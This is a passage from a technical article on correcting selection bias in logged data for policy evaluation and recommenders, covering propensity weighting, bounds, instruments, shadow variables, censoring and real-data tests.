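so relative errors matter, and small propensities leave little room for them. If the true propensity is 2 percent and the estimate is 1 percent, each record counts twice as much as it should. The opposite error makes it count half as much. Underestimates also increase the variance, because they make the weights larger.

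*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with language models. Tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer may include only correct answers, which can distort the results. The true rate for all answers was 50.7 percent. The researchers estimated the probability of a correct answer from the number of reasoning steps and weighted the correct answers accordingly. Two versions of this correction gave 56.4 and 55.5 percent, removing only 23 and 34 percent of the gap between the rate for correct answers and the true rate. No weight in the first version was above 4, so extreme weights were not the problem. The correction probably fell short because correctness depended on more than the number of steps.

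Extreme weights are easier to detect than wrong ones. A common check is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 999 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 4. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate when this number is below 1 percent of the log, as it is here. But an estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large. When the analyst gives all of B's records the same weight of 1.6, the effective sample size is the full 625, but the estimate is wrong by 30 points.

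### Learners that exploit the weights

An estimate that is unbiased for any one policy can be badly wrong for the policy with the highest estimate among many. This is partly due to chance, but a learner can also raise a policy's estimate by changing the weights.

Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. In a version of their example, there are 100 kinds of input and 100 actions, and the behaviour policy chooses at random. The right action earns 2 and any other earns 1. If every input in a small log is different, a learner can repeat each logged action. Each record then has a weight of 100, so the estimated reward is at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2. If 2 is subtracted from every reward, most logged rewards become negative, and a policy that avoids every logged action gets an estimate of zero, the same as the best policy's true value.

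*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) addresses the unlimited variance of propensity-weighted estimates with a training objective that penalises policies whose estimates vary a lot. Self-normalizing the estimate also helps, because it then can't exceed the highest logged reward, and subtracting a constant from all rewards doesn't change which policy looks best. But Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, found that a learner can still selectively avoid the logged actions in bad starting states.

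Suppose that half of a hospital's patients arrive mildly ill and 90 percent of them recover, while only 40 percent of the severely ill recover. A learned policy copies the doctors' treatment of mild cases but gives each severely ill patient a treatment other than the one logged for that patient. Every severe case has a weight of zero, so the self-normalized estimate of the policy's recovery rate is 90 percent. The policy looks excellent because the estimate ignores the severely ill, who would still be half of the hospital's patients under any policy.

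Testing the policy on held-out patients may not reveal the error. If doctors rarely gave severely ill patients those treatments, most severe cases in the test set will also have zero weight. Limiting the policy to treatments the doctors might have given isn't enough either, because a finite log won't contain every such treatment for every kind of patient.

Liu and colleagues instead allow an action only if someone in the log took it in the same state or a very similar one. In a simulator of tumour treatment, they scored policies from 0 for random treatment to 100 for the best policy found by direct practice. Their method scored 96, and its estimate on held-out data was about 1 point too low. A learner with self-normalized, clipped weights and a variance penalty scored 77 on average, with wide variation over the five runs, and its estimate was 16 points too high. In a version of the simulator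 where the recorded state contained everything relevant, their method scored 90, while a cautious method based on value estimates scored almost 100.

On hospital records of sepsis patients, the new method had an estimated score of 92, compared with 87 for the learner with the variance penalty and 81 for the doctors. But the two learners' scores are self-normalized estimates, which this kind of avoidance can inflate. The new method's effective sample size was 437 out of 2,995 test patients, compared with 289 for the other learner, so its estimate at least used more of the data.

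Self-normalizing can even favor policies that choose actions at or beyond the edge of the logged data. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a system that chooses numerical settings and has logged only a limited range of them. Moving the policy to the edge of that range or beyond shrinks the total weight in the denominator, which raises the estimate.

The recording weights do not create this incentive if the analyst fixes them before training. For example, a model that predicts film ratings can then change its predictions but not how much each rating counts.

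### Choosing the worse of two policies

Weighting can also mislead a developer who only wants to compare two policies. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method fair if it picks the better policy more often than the worse one. Choosing the policy with the higher weighted estimate can fail this test even though the estimates are unbiased.

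In one example, an agent moves along a chain of ten states for 200 steps. Going left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Going right earns nothing until the last state, where it earns 10 each time. A policy that goes right 99 percent of the time earns about 1,730 on average, while one that goes left 99 percent of the time earns about 198. With 1,000 episodes logged under a behaviour policy that chose at random, ordinary weighting rated the worse policy higher about 60 percent of the time, and self-normalized weighting did so about 95 percent of the time.

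The better policy earns its high rewards in long runs of steps to the right, which are rare in the log, so the estimate of its value is usually much too low and occasionally enormous. The estimate is correct on average over many logs, but a developer has only one.

The method can also favour policies that do well in short episodes. In a second example, half of the episodes have 2 steps and half have 80. One policy does well only in the short episodes and earns 1.39 on average, and the other does well only in the long ones and earns about 39.6. The median weighted estimate was 0.98 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second, because the product of 80 ratios is nearly always tiny and the long episodes therefore received almost no weight. This matters in systems such as educational games and chatbots, where people can leave at any time and a better policy may keep them longer.

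Doroudi and colleagues prove that ordinary weighting chooses fairly if

w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂ ≤ (true difference in value) × √(2n / ln 2)

where w₁ and w₂ are the largest possible weights for the two policies, V₁ and V₂ are their largest possible values, and n is the number of episodes. If values can't exceed 1, the policies differ by 0.1 and no weight exceeds 4, about 2,200 episodes are enough. With the million-fold weights of the 20-step example, the guarantee needs about 150 trillion. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Because nobody knows the true difference in advance, their algorithm asks the developer to choose the smallest difference that matters, and it declines to compare the policies if the log is too small.

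### Weights in training

A developer can also put the weights directly into the quantity that training minimises, called the loss. For a value function, the weighted loss is

loss = Σ (1/kᵢ) × (targetᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ))²

In the one-step example, the target for B is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With weights of 1 and 4, the value that minimises the loss is 0.5, the true success rate.

For episodes that may break off early, Wang and colleagues define a dropout propensity λ, the probability that an episode ends right after an action. It can depend on the reward and next state that would have followed. Each recorded step gets a weight of 1/(1 − λ). If patients who get worse overnight leave the log 20 percent of the time and other patients 5 percent of the time, their recorded steps get weights of 1.25 and 1.05. Since this corrects one step at a time, it doesn't require multiplying weights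 across the whole episode.

A reward model can use the same kind of loss, with 1/k multiplying the prediction error for each rated answer. This works for explicit ratings but not for passive signals such as copying an answer, because a user who doesn't copy it may still like it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, therefore train two models together. One predicts the probability q that the user liked the answer, and the other predicts the probability t that the user would copy it if they liked it. Bayes' rule gives:

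probability that the user liked an uncopied answer = q × (1 − t) / (1 − q × t)

If q is 0.6 and t is 0.5, this is 0.43, so the uncopied answer counts as 43 percent liked and 57 percent disliked. The researchers prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. But the copying rate gives only q × t, which is 30 percent here. It would also be 30 percent if every user liked the answer and 30 percent of them copied it, so separating q from t requires assumptions about how they vary between answers.

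For success conditioning, the weighted loss over the recorded successes is

loss = −Σ (1/k₊(sᵢ, aᵢ)) × log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

When the log contained 30 percent of A's successes and 90 percent of B's, it held 180 successes for A and 450 for B. Weighting each A success by 1/0.3 and each B success by 1/0.9 brings the totals to 600 and 500, and the policy again chooses A 55 percent of the time.

Dividing by the action propensity as well would make the new policy choose actions in proportion to their success rates, however often the behaviour policy took them. In the earlier example, two arms succeed 90 and 10 percent of the time, and the good arm made up only 10 percent of the log. The extra weights would make the new policy pull the good arm 90 percent of the time, raising the policy's success rate from 50 to 82 percent. But if the behaviour policy had already pulled the good arm 99 percent of the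 time, the same weights would lower that share to 90 percent and the success rate from 89 to 82 percent. Russo's guarantee that success conditioning does no harm applies only without the extra weights.

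## What can be done when recording depends on an outcome nobody saw?

Giving B's recorded failures a weight of 4 corrects the log, but only an analyst who already knows that three quarters of them are missing could choose that weight. Suppose the analyst knows only that B had 1,000 attempts. The log shows 500 successes and 125 failures, so 375 outcomes are missing. If all 375 were failures, the right weights are 1 for successes and 4 for failures. If 300 of them were successes, the right weight is 1.6 for both. The records require only that

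500 × w₊ + 125 × w₋ = 1,000

where w₊ and w₋ are the weights for successes and failures. This is one equation with two unknowns.

Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the problem can persist even if the analyst knows the formulas for the recording propensity and the outcomes except for a few numbers in each. In *Statistical Methods for Missing Data and Composite Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2023) advises analysts to include as many observed variables as possible to make missingness at random more plausible. That doesn't help much if B's failures are missing because they crashed the computer that keeps the log. The analyst then needs an extra assumption or extra data.

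### Bounds

The least demanding option is to work out the best and worst cases. If all 375 missing attempts failed, B's success rate is 50 percent, and if they all succeeded, it is 87.5 percent. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind in work published from 1989 onwards. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the true average lies between

recorded share × recorded average

and

recorded share × recorded average + missing share

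The width of the range equals the missing share, so collecting more episodes in the same way does not narrow it. The log contains all of A's attempts, so A's rate is known to be 60 percent. This is inside B's range, so the analyst can't tell which action is better. If only 100 of B's attempts were missing, and the log showed 500 successes and 400 failures, B's range would be 50 to 60 percent and A would be at least as good.

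A developer may have to choose anyway, and two cautious rules give opposite answers. Under the first, the developer picks the action with the better worst case, which is A, because its worst case is 60 percent and B's is 50. Under the second, the developer limits the possible loss from a wrong choice by picking B, which can be at most 10 points worse than A, while A can be up to 27.5 points worse than B.

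Bounds also require a count of the attempts. Without one, any number of B's failures could be missing, and its success rate could be almost anything. Bounds require limits on the possible outcomes too, and wide limits give wide bounds. Suppose the delivery robot took the shortcut 1,000 times and the log contains 900 deliveries worth 9 points each. The missing trips could each be worth anything from −20 to 9, so the shortcut's average value is between 6.1 and 9 points. The long way is worth 7 points, which is inside this range even though only a tenth of the shortcut trips are missing.

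Sometimes the analyst knows the direction of the selection. If successes are at least as likely as failures to be logged, B's true rate can't exceed the complete-case estimate of 80 percent. The range then shrinks to 50–80 percent, which still includes A's rate of 60 percent.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under different assumptions about the missing outcomes, to see how strong the selection must be to change the conclusion. For B, the observed odds of success are 4, and dividing them by the ratio of the recording propensity for successes to that for failures gives the true odds.

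| How many times as likely successes are to be recorded as failures | B's true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.57 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.67 | 60% |
| 4 | 50% |

B is better than A unless successes are more than 2.67 times as likely as failures to reach the log. An engineer who knows how often a failed attempt crashes the computer may be able to judge whether a ratio that high is plausible. Ratios below 0.57 or above 4 would contradict the count of 1,000 attempts, so the top and bottom rows match the bounds.

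For outcomes with more than two values, such as star ratings, the analyst can use a formula like

odds that the log contains outcome y = exp(g + ψ × y)

where g depends only on observed things and ψ is the strength of the selection. If ψ is zero, the data are missing at random. If it is 0.5 per star, a five-star opinion has about 7.4 times the odds of being logged that a one-star opinion has. The analyst tries several values of ψ and reports the result for each. The records don't favour any of these values, though outside knowledge may, as with the rough guesses about how often chatbot users leave ratings.

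### Lenient and strict judges

An instrument changes the chance that an outcome is recorded but has no other connection with the outcome. Researchers have found one in bail decisions, a standard example of selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that person. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the decisions it is meant to improve. The judge's leniency serves as the instrument, because more lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would detain, and the court can then observe their outcomes.

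Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of those 90 fail to return. If the judge had released all 100, between 18 and 28 would have failed to return. A strict judge releases 60 of 100, and 6 of those 60 fail to return, so the range is 6 to 46. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, so the narrower range of 18 to 28 applies to both.

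Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use differences in leniency to compare an algorithm with judges, a method they call contraction. In this example, the algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk and hypothetically jails the riskiest 30, which leaves 60 released, the same number as under the strict judge. If 4 of those 60 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge, who released 6 defendants who failed to return. The outcomes of all 60 are known because the lenient judge actually released them.

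Contraction can test only policies that are stricter than the most lenient judge. It also gives the algorithm some advantage, because the ten people that judge jailed stay in jail. If the judge jailed them because of something noticed in court that isn't in the file, an algorithm working alone might have released them.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions in New York City. In their simulations, an algorithm could reduce failures to appear in court, their main measure of crime, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear. Contraction alone could not produce these figures, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records,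 then checked how the gains changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested. They also considered that judges may have other concerns, such as violent crime or racial inequity.

A common objection is that judges differ in more than leniency. They may have different preferences and prior beliefs, and may read the same evidence differently. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* examines how such differences can violate average monotonicity, the condition that each defendant is, on the whole, more likely to go free under judges with higher release rates.

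This objection does not affect the range of 18 to 28, which requires only random assignment. It matters when analysts extend the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. In the example, a straight line through the two judges' results predicts that 22 of 100 would fail to return. If the strict judge is also better at spotting risky defendants, that line mixes the effects of skill and leniency.

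### Heckman's model

James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979) gives a single estimate instead of a range, by assuming a particular shape for what is missing. A typical use is to study wages, which are observed only for people who have jobs. In the model, an outcome enters the data when a hidden score is above some threshold, and the outcome and the score jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then

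recorded average = true average + ρσ × φ(z) / Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share recorded, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the corresponding point, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is its correlation with the hidden score.

Suppose viewers' enjoyment of a film has a true average of 3, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the hidden score. The site reminds a random half of viewers to leave a rating, and 50 percent of them do, compared with 10 percent of the others. The ratio φ/Φ is 0.80 for the reminded group and 1.75 for the other, so their recorded averages are 3.40 and 3.88. The analyst sees only these averages and the response rates, but can calculate the ratios from the response rates. The averages differ by half as much as the ratios, so ρσ is 0.5 and the true average is 3.40 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 3.0.

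The reminder is an instrument, and it shows how the recorded average changes between response rates of 10 and 50 percent. Extrapolating from there to 100 percent depends on the assumed bell curve. A straight line through the same two points would fit the data equally well but put the true average at 2.8. Without the reminder or another instrument, the whole correction would depend on the assumed shape.

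### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is related to the missing outcome but does not affect whether that outcome is recorded, once the outcome itself and everything else observed are taken into account. It is close to the reverse of an instrument, which affects recording but not the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe a study of children's mental health in Connecticut in which some teachers did not submit their assessments. A teacher's view of a child might have affected whether the teacher responded. A separate report from the child's parents would be related to the teacher's view, but would be unlikely to affect whether the teacher responded once that view was taken into account.

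To see how this supplies the missing equation, suppose a separate camera labels the result of every attempt with B as "good" or "bad". The label is sometimes wrong, but it is always available.

| Camera label | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | Missing outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 25 | 75 | 500 |
| Bad | 100 | 100 | 300 | 500 |

If recording depends on the true outcome but not on the label, the same two weights must work in both rows:

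400 × w₊ + 25 × w₋ = 500

100 × w₊ + 100 × w₋ = 500

The only solution is w₊ = 1 and w₋ = 4, which gives B's true success rate of 50 percent. The analyst did not need to know in advance how accurate the camera was. But if its labels were unrelated to success, the two equations would be equivalent and would not determine w₊ and w₋.

The method also fails if the label affects recording. Suppose the log had 15 failures labelled good and 110 labelled bad, because failures that the camera mislabelled were less likely to be saved. With the other numbers unchanged, the method would give weights of about 1.12 and 3.53 and a success rate of 56 percent. An analyst can detect some violations because they produce a weight below 1, which is impossible, but this one can't be detected that way.

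For episodes that may break off early, Wang and colleagues choose the dropout propensity λ so that

average of [R / (1 − λ) − 1] × h(Z) = 0

where R is 1 if the next step is in the log and 0 if it isn't, Z is the shadow variable, and h is a function that the analyst chooses. Setting h to 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one gives the equation for the first row of the table, and swapping the numbers gives the other. One version of the method assumes a complete formula for λ. A more flexible version uses the sensitivity formula with ψ, but estimates ψ from the data instead of trying different values.

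They tested both versions on simulated ten-step episodes in which a higher reward made dropping out more likely. The coverage in the table is the share of 95 percent confidence intervals, over 250 repetitions, that contained the true value.

| Method | Bias, 500 episodes | Coverage, 500 episodes | Bias, 1,000 episodes | Coverage, 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case | −0.60 | 90% | −0.61 | 82% |
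| Weighted, complete formula | −0.02 | 98% | −0.02 | 94% |
| Weighted, flexible formula | 0.02 | 96% | 0.00 | 93% |

Doubling the data left the complete-case bias unchanged but narrowed the intervals, so more of them missed the true value. When dropping out depended on the previous reward, which the log contained, the data were missing at random. Complete-case and weighted estimates both had a bias of about −0.03 in this case, consistent with the theorem that complete-case estimates are sound when data are missing at random. The simulation favoured weighting because it was designed to include a valid shadow variable.

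### Early discharge from intensive care

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to hospital records from the 48 hours after patients developed sepsis. About 72 percent of the patients had incomplete records, mostly because they left intensive care early, as healthier patients tend to do. The few deaths in this period are a different problem, because a patient who died has no later health score to recover.

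The shadow variable was the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness. It helps predict the patient's present health, and the researchers assume it has no further influence on discharge once present health is known. That may not be quite true, because a doctor might wait longer to discharge a patient who has only just woken up than one who has been alert for days.

On the real records, weighting made very little difference. The estimated value of the doctors' own policy rose from 2.36 to 2.38, with a standard error of about 0.34. For one learned policy, it rose from 5.00 to 5.12, with a standard error of about 0.61. Both increases are in the expected direction, but nobody knows the true values, so we can't tell from this whether the weighted estimates are more accurate.

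To create a test with a known answer, the researchers took 4,490 complete records and cut some short using an artificial rule that depended on the patient's next consciousness score.

| Policy | Complete records | After deletion, unweighted | After deletion, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Learned policy 1 (DQN) | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Learned policy 2 (Dueling DQN) | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
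| Learned policy 3 (BCQ) | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Weighting removed most of the error, but the intervals stayed wide; the one for the doctors' policy ran from about 0 to 2. The unweighted estimates were all too low, but they ranked the four policies correctly, so a hospital that only wanted to pick the best one would have made the same choice without the correction. The ranking may have stayed correct because the deletion rule did not depend on the treatment. The rule also did not depend on the previous consciousness score, so the test could not show what happens if the shadow variable is invalid.

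### Missing rewards in continuing episodes

Sometimes an outcome is missing but the episode continues. A patient may skip a questionnaire about quality of life while the hospital goes on recording laboratory results. In such cases, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the next state as the shadow variable, so analysts don't have to find a separate measurement. Their method also doesn't require a formula for why rewards are missing.

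It uses a bridge function, which turns the shadow variable into a stand-in for the missing reward that is right on average. In the camera example, 80 percent of recorded successes and 20 percent of recorded failures have a good label. The stand-ins for good and bad labels must average 1 for successes and 0 for failures:

0.8 × b(good) + 0.2 × b(bad) = 1

0.2 × b(good) + 0.8 × b(bad) = 0

The solution is 4/3 for a good label and −1/3 for a bad one. Neither value is a possible outcome for a single attempt, but their sum over the missing attempts is correct. The 75 with good labels add 100 and the 300 with bad labels subtract 100, which gives a total of zero, and none of the missing attempts succeeded.

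The next state must meet the conditions for a shadow variable. The method can be biased if, for example, patients skip a questionnaire because they are about to be moved to another ward and the next state includes the move. The next state must also contain enough information to distinguish the possible rewards. Another advance is that the method can evaluate policies that react to missing outcomes, such as giving a lower dose when the last result is unavailable.

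Wei and colleagues tested the method on records of 13,943 sepsis patients. They hid some of the rewards, mostly low ones, and estimated the value of a policy whose actions depend on which rewards are missing. The reference value in the table therefore changes between rows, even though it comes from fitted Q evaluation with all the rewards.

| Rewards hidden | Reference value | Bridge function | Weighting | Ignoring missing rewards |
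|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 |

The bridge function was the most accurate throughout, and its estimate was nearly perfect with a fifth of the rewards hidden. With 80 percent hidden, its estimate was more than twice the reference value, although Wei and colleagues say that it stays close to the reference even when many rewards are missing. The standard error there was only 0.03, which did not reflect the size of the error. The weighting method adapted a method that Wang and colleagues designed for episodes that break off.

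The test was also easier than many real problems. The reward was the change in a patient's organ failure score, and the recorded states included that score, so subtracting each score from the next would have recovered every hidden reward. The test would be harder if the next state gave only a rough indication of the reward.

### Censored survival times

A record may also give part of the outcome. If a customer is still subscribed when a study ends after eight months, the analyst knows that the customer stayed for at least eight months. Statisticians call such a time censored. Treating it as the moment when the customer left makes the policy look worse than it is. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, show that the usual weighted and doubly robust estimates then approach

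S(t) × G(t)

where S(t) is the true chance of lasting beyond time t and G(t) is the chance that observation continues beyond t. If 60 percent of customers stay for more than a year, and the company can follow 70 percent of them for that long, the estimate is 42 percent. Dividing by 0.7 restores the correct figure. The researchers combine this correction with action weights, so that analysts can evaluate a new policy from censored times. Even the doubly robust version needs a correct model of censoring.

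They tested the method on a simulation built from Starbucks customer data, where the outcome was the time until a customer's first purchase after an offer. Ordinary action weighting had a mean squared error of 216.7. Correcting for censoring reduced it to 11.8, and the doubly robust version to 10.7. The effect on decisions was much smaller. With a limited budget, policies trained with the corrected doubly robust estimate shortened the average time to purchase by about 2 percent compared with those trained without the correction.

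Kubota and colleagues assume that censoring is unrelated to the true survival time among customers with the same recorded features and the same offer, so their method covers times that are missing at random in this sense. It would still be biased if a clinic lost touch with patients because they were getting sicker in ways the log didn't show.

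## Do the corrections work on real data?

Propensities can be correct by design in a proof or a simulation, but nobody knows the true ones for a real log. Checking a correction therefore requires a second dataset in which what people saw or received was assigned at random. Researchers apply the correction to the self-selected data and see whether the result agrees with the randomized data. This is closer to practice than the deletion test on the sepsis records, where the researchers wrote the rule that removed the data.

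Researchers usually test corrections for recommenders by training a model on ratings of items people chose, then having it predict their ratings of random items. For other decisions, researchers can use a within-study comparison, in which they estimate an effect twice in the same population, once from people's own choices and once from a randomized experiment.

### Random songs and random coats

Schnabel and colleagues tested weighting on the Yahoo! radio data and on the coat ratings. In the Yahoo! training set, 15,400 users gave over 300,000 ratings to songs they had chosen to rate. The test set is the 54,000 ratings that 5,400 of those users gave to random songs. For the coats, 290 online workers browsed a mock shop with 300 coats, looking for the one they most wanted to buy. Each then rated 24 coats they had looked at, for the training set, and 16 random coats, for the test set.

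| Data | Measure | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! | Average error, in stars | 1.154 | 0.810 |
| Yahoo! | Mean squared error | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats | Average error, in stars | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| Coats | Mean squared error | 1.202 | 1.093 |

Weighting also beat two versions of a more complicated model that predicts both the ratings and which ones are missing. On the Yahoo! data, an earlier model by Marlin and Zemel had a slightly lower average error, 0.770 stars, but a higher squared error.

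The squared error fell by 48 percent for the songs and only 9 percent for the coats. The source of the propensities may be part of the reason. For the songs, the researchers used Bayes' rule:

propensity of an r-star opinion = share of r-star ratings among chosen songs × share of all possible ratings in the log / share of r-star ratings among random songs

*Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020) reports that five-star ratings make up 24.6 percent of the training set and 2.6 percent of the test set. The log contains about 2 percent of all possible ratings, so the propensity of a five-star opinion is 0.246 × 0.02 / 0.026, or about 19 percent, and each five-star rating gets a weight of about 5. The denominator can't come from the log, so Schnabel and colleagues estimated it from 5 percent of the random ratings, about 2,700, and tested the model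 on the rest.

For the coats, they predicted the propensities from recorded features, such as the worker's age and the coat's colour, without using any random ratings. This method assumes the ratings are missing at random given those features. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the random ratings caused the difference in results.

### Smaller errors, similar rankings

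A recommender mainly needs to put the right songs at the top, and the evidence that weighting helps with this is weaker. In *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023) measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Yahoo! | Coats |
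|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.727 | 0.747 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.723 | 0.760 |
| Doubly robust | 0.724 | 0.765 |
| Weighting, balanced with random ratings | 0.727 | 0.771 |
| AutoDebias | 0.741 | 0.766 |
| AutoDebias, balanced with random ratings | 0.749 | 0.772 |

On the Yahoo! data, ordinary weighting ranked songs no better than no correction. This is compatible with the large drop in error that Schnabel and colleagues found. When the chance of recording an outcome depends only on the outcome itself, the estimates are too high but keep their order, so correcting them can reduce the error without changing the ranking much.

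Li and colleagues blame hidden factors that affect both the rating and the chance of recording it. They show that, even when the propensities are right given everything recorded, the bias of a weighted average is

covariance of (R − k) / k with Y

where R is 1 for a recorded outcome and 0 for a missing one, k is the propensity given the recorded features, and Y is the quantity to be averaged. For action B, whose successes all reached the log but only a quarter of whose failures did, k is 0.625 for every attempt. The first term then averages 0.6 for successes and −0.6 for failures. As half the attempts succeeded, the covariance is 0.3, which is exactly the gap between the estimated success rate of 80 percent and the true rate of 50.

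Their remedy uses the same 5 percent share of random ratings to set an extra weight for each self-selected rating. It chooses the weights so that the model's average error on the weighted ratings matches its average error on the random ones. Among the weights that achieve this, it favours the most even ones. AutoDebias, an earlier method, uses random ratings to tune the models of propensities and outcomes, and it gained more from them on the songs. Simply adding the random ratings to the training set raised the Yahoo! score only from 0.727 to 0.730.

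### Calibrated propensities

Poor propensity estimates may also explain small gains. A propensity model is calibrated if, among all the user–item pairs to which it gives a propensity of 30 percent, 30 percent are in the log. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation*, found average gaps between predicted and actual rates of 14.6 percentage points on the coats and 11.3 on the Yahoo! songs. Platt scaling, which passes the model's output through a fitted S-shaped curve, cut these gaps to 4.3 and 3.0 points.

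They then trained recommenders with both sets of weights. Compared with using no weights, the uncalibrated weights improved six ranking measures by an average of 0.5 percent for the coats and 0.3 percent for the songs, while the calibrated weights improved them by 2.3 and 1.8 percent. The calibrated weights also did better than the uncalibrated ones on KuaiRand, a much larger set of video data with over a million randomized records.

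Perfect calibration is not enough to make the weighted estimate unbiased, although Hu and colleagues argue that it is. For action B, a propensity of 62.5 percent for every attempt is perfectly calibrated but leaves the whole 30-point error. Calibration can show whether the right number of records is missing, but not whether the missing records are mostly failures. The calibration gaps are also measured in absolute terms, while the bias depends on relative errors. The Yahoo! log contains only 2 percent of possible ratings, so an average gap of 3 points may still be large.

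### Simulators built from biased logs

Developers sometimes train a recommender on simulated users instead of real ones. If the simulated users are built from a biased log, they will like more items than real users would. Huang and colleagues built two simulators from the same self-selected ratings, one with propensity weights and one without. In both, a simulated user clicks on an item if its predicted rating is above three stars. They then trained a Q-learning recommender on each simulator, with ten recommendations per user.

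During practice, the recommender in the unweighted simulator collected more clicks. The researchers then moved both recommenders to a third simulator, built from the random ratings, where the other recommender usually did better. A developer who relied on the practice scores would therefore usually have picked the worse recommender.

The exception was a test on the Yahoo! data in which the recommenders could recommend only songs that each user had rated in the random sample. The two recommenders performed about equally in this test. Huang and colleagues suggest that with only ten songs available per user, the recommenders could not choose what they normally would. But in the Yahoo! test that favoured weighting, another model had filled in most of the "true" ratings.

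Weighting reduced the squared error of the predicted ratings from 2.26 to 1.52 for the songs and from 1.22 to 1.13 for the coats. It raised the share of correctly predicted clicks from 76 to 89 percent for the songs but lowered it slightly, from 83.0 to 82.7 percent, for the coats. High accuracy is easy to reach when clicks are rare. In a synthetic dataset from the same study, weighting raised accuracy from 85.6 to 90.1 percent, but predicting that nobody clicks would have scored 91.2 percent.

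The synthetic data also let the researchers vary how strongly people's opinions affected recording. The weighted simulator produced the better recommender when selection was strong, but a worse one over ten recommendations when selection was weak, probably because the noise the weights added hurt more than the reduction in bias helped.

### Search clicks at Baidu

Researchers have published many papers on correcting search clicks for position bias, but have tested most of the corrections on simulated clicks. The Chinese search company Baidu released a log of 1.2 billion real search sessions, along with experts' relevance ratings for the results of about 7,000 queries. The researchers who released it tried four standard corrections and found that none clearly beat training on the raw clicks.

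In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected a problem with those experiments, partly because a random ordering of the results scored higher than every model. The original team had also used position weights from a software package instead of estimating them from Baidu's data. Hager and colleagues cleaned the log, trained new models and estimated the position bias in four ways. Three compared click rates for the same result at different places on the page, and the fourth used results with similar content. All four estimates showed a strong bias towards the top of the page.

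The propensity here is the estimated chance that users look at a position. The researchers clipped the weights so that no click could count more than ten times as much as a click in first place. The table gives scores for the top ten results, based on the experts' ratings. The small networks used fixed features from a language model, and the other models were language models trained from scratch.

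| Model | Raw clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, scoring each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small network, comparing results in a list | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model, scoring each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model, comparing results in a list | 8.48 | 7.45 |

A random order scored 6.69. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that matches the words of the query to those of the document, uses no clicks and scored 9.54, better than every click-trained model. For the small networks, the choice between scoring results separately and comparing them mattered more than any correction. The researchers appear to have trained each language model only once, so the large losses in the last two rows may be partly due to chance.

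Every correction that Hager and colleagues could test did predict clicks better than the raw model. This leaves open whether the corrections failed or the expert ratings were the wrong test. Experts and users may disagree about which results are useful. The experts also rated results from the top 1,000 candidates for each query, while the models learned only from the top ten. Unlike the tests with random songs, expert ratings do not show what users would have clicked if the results had been in random order.

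Other explanations concern the log itself. Baidu's ranking system was already good, so position and relevance were correlated. The log did not include the system's scores. The same result probably appeared in different positions for reasons the log didn't record, rather than because of random shuffling. Users may also behave in more complicated ways than the position model assumes.

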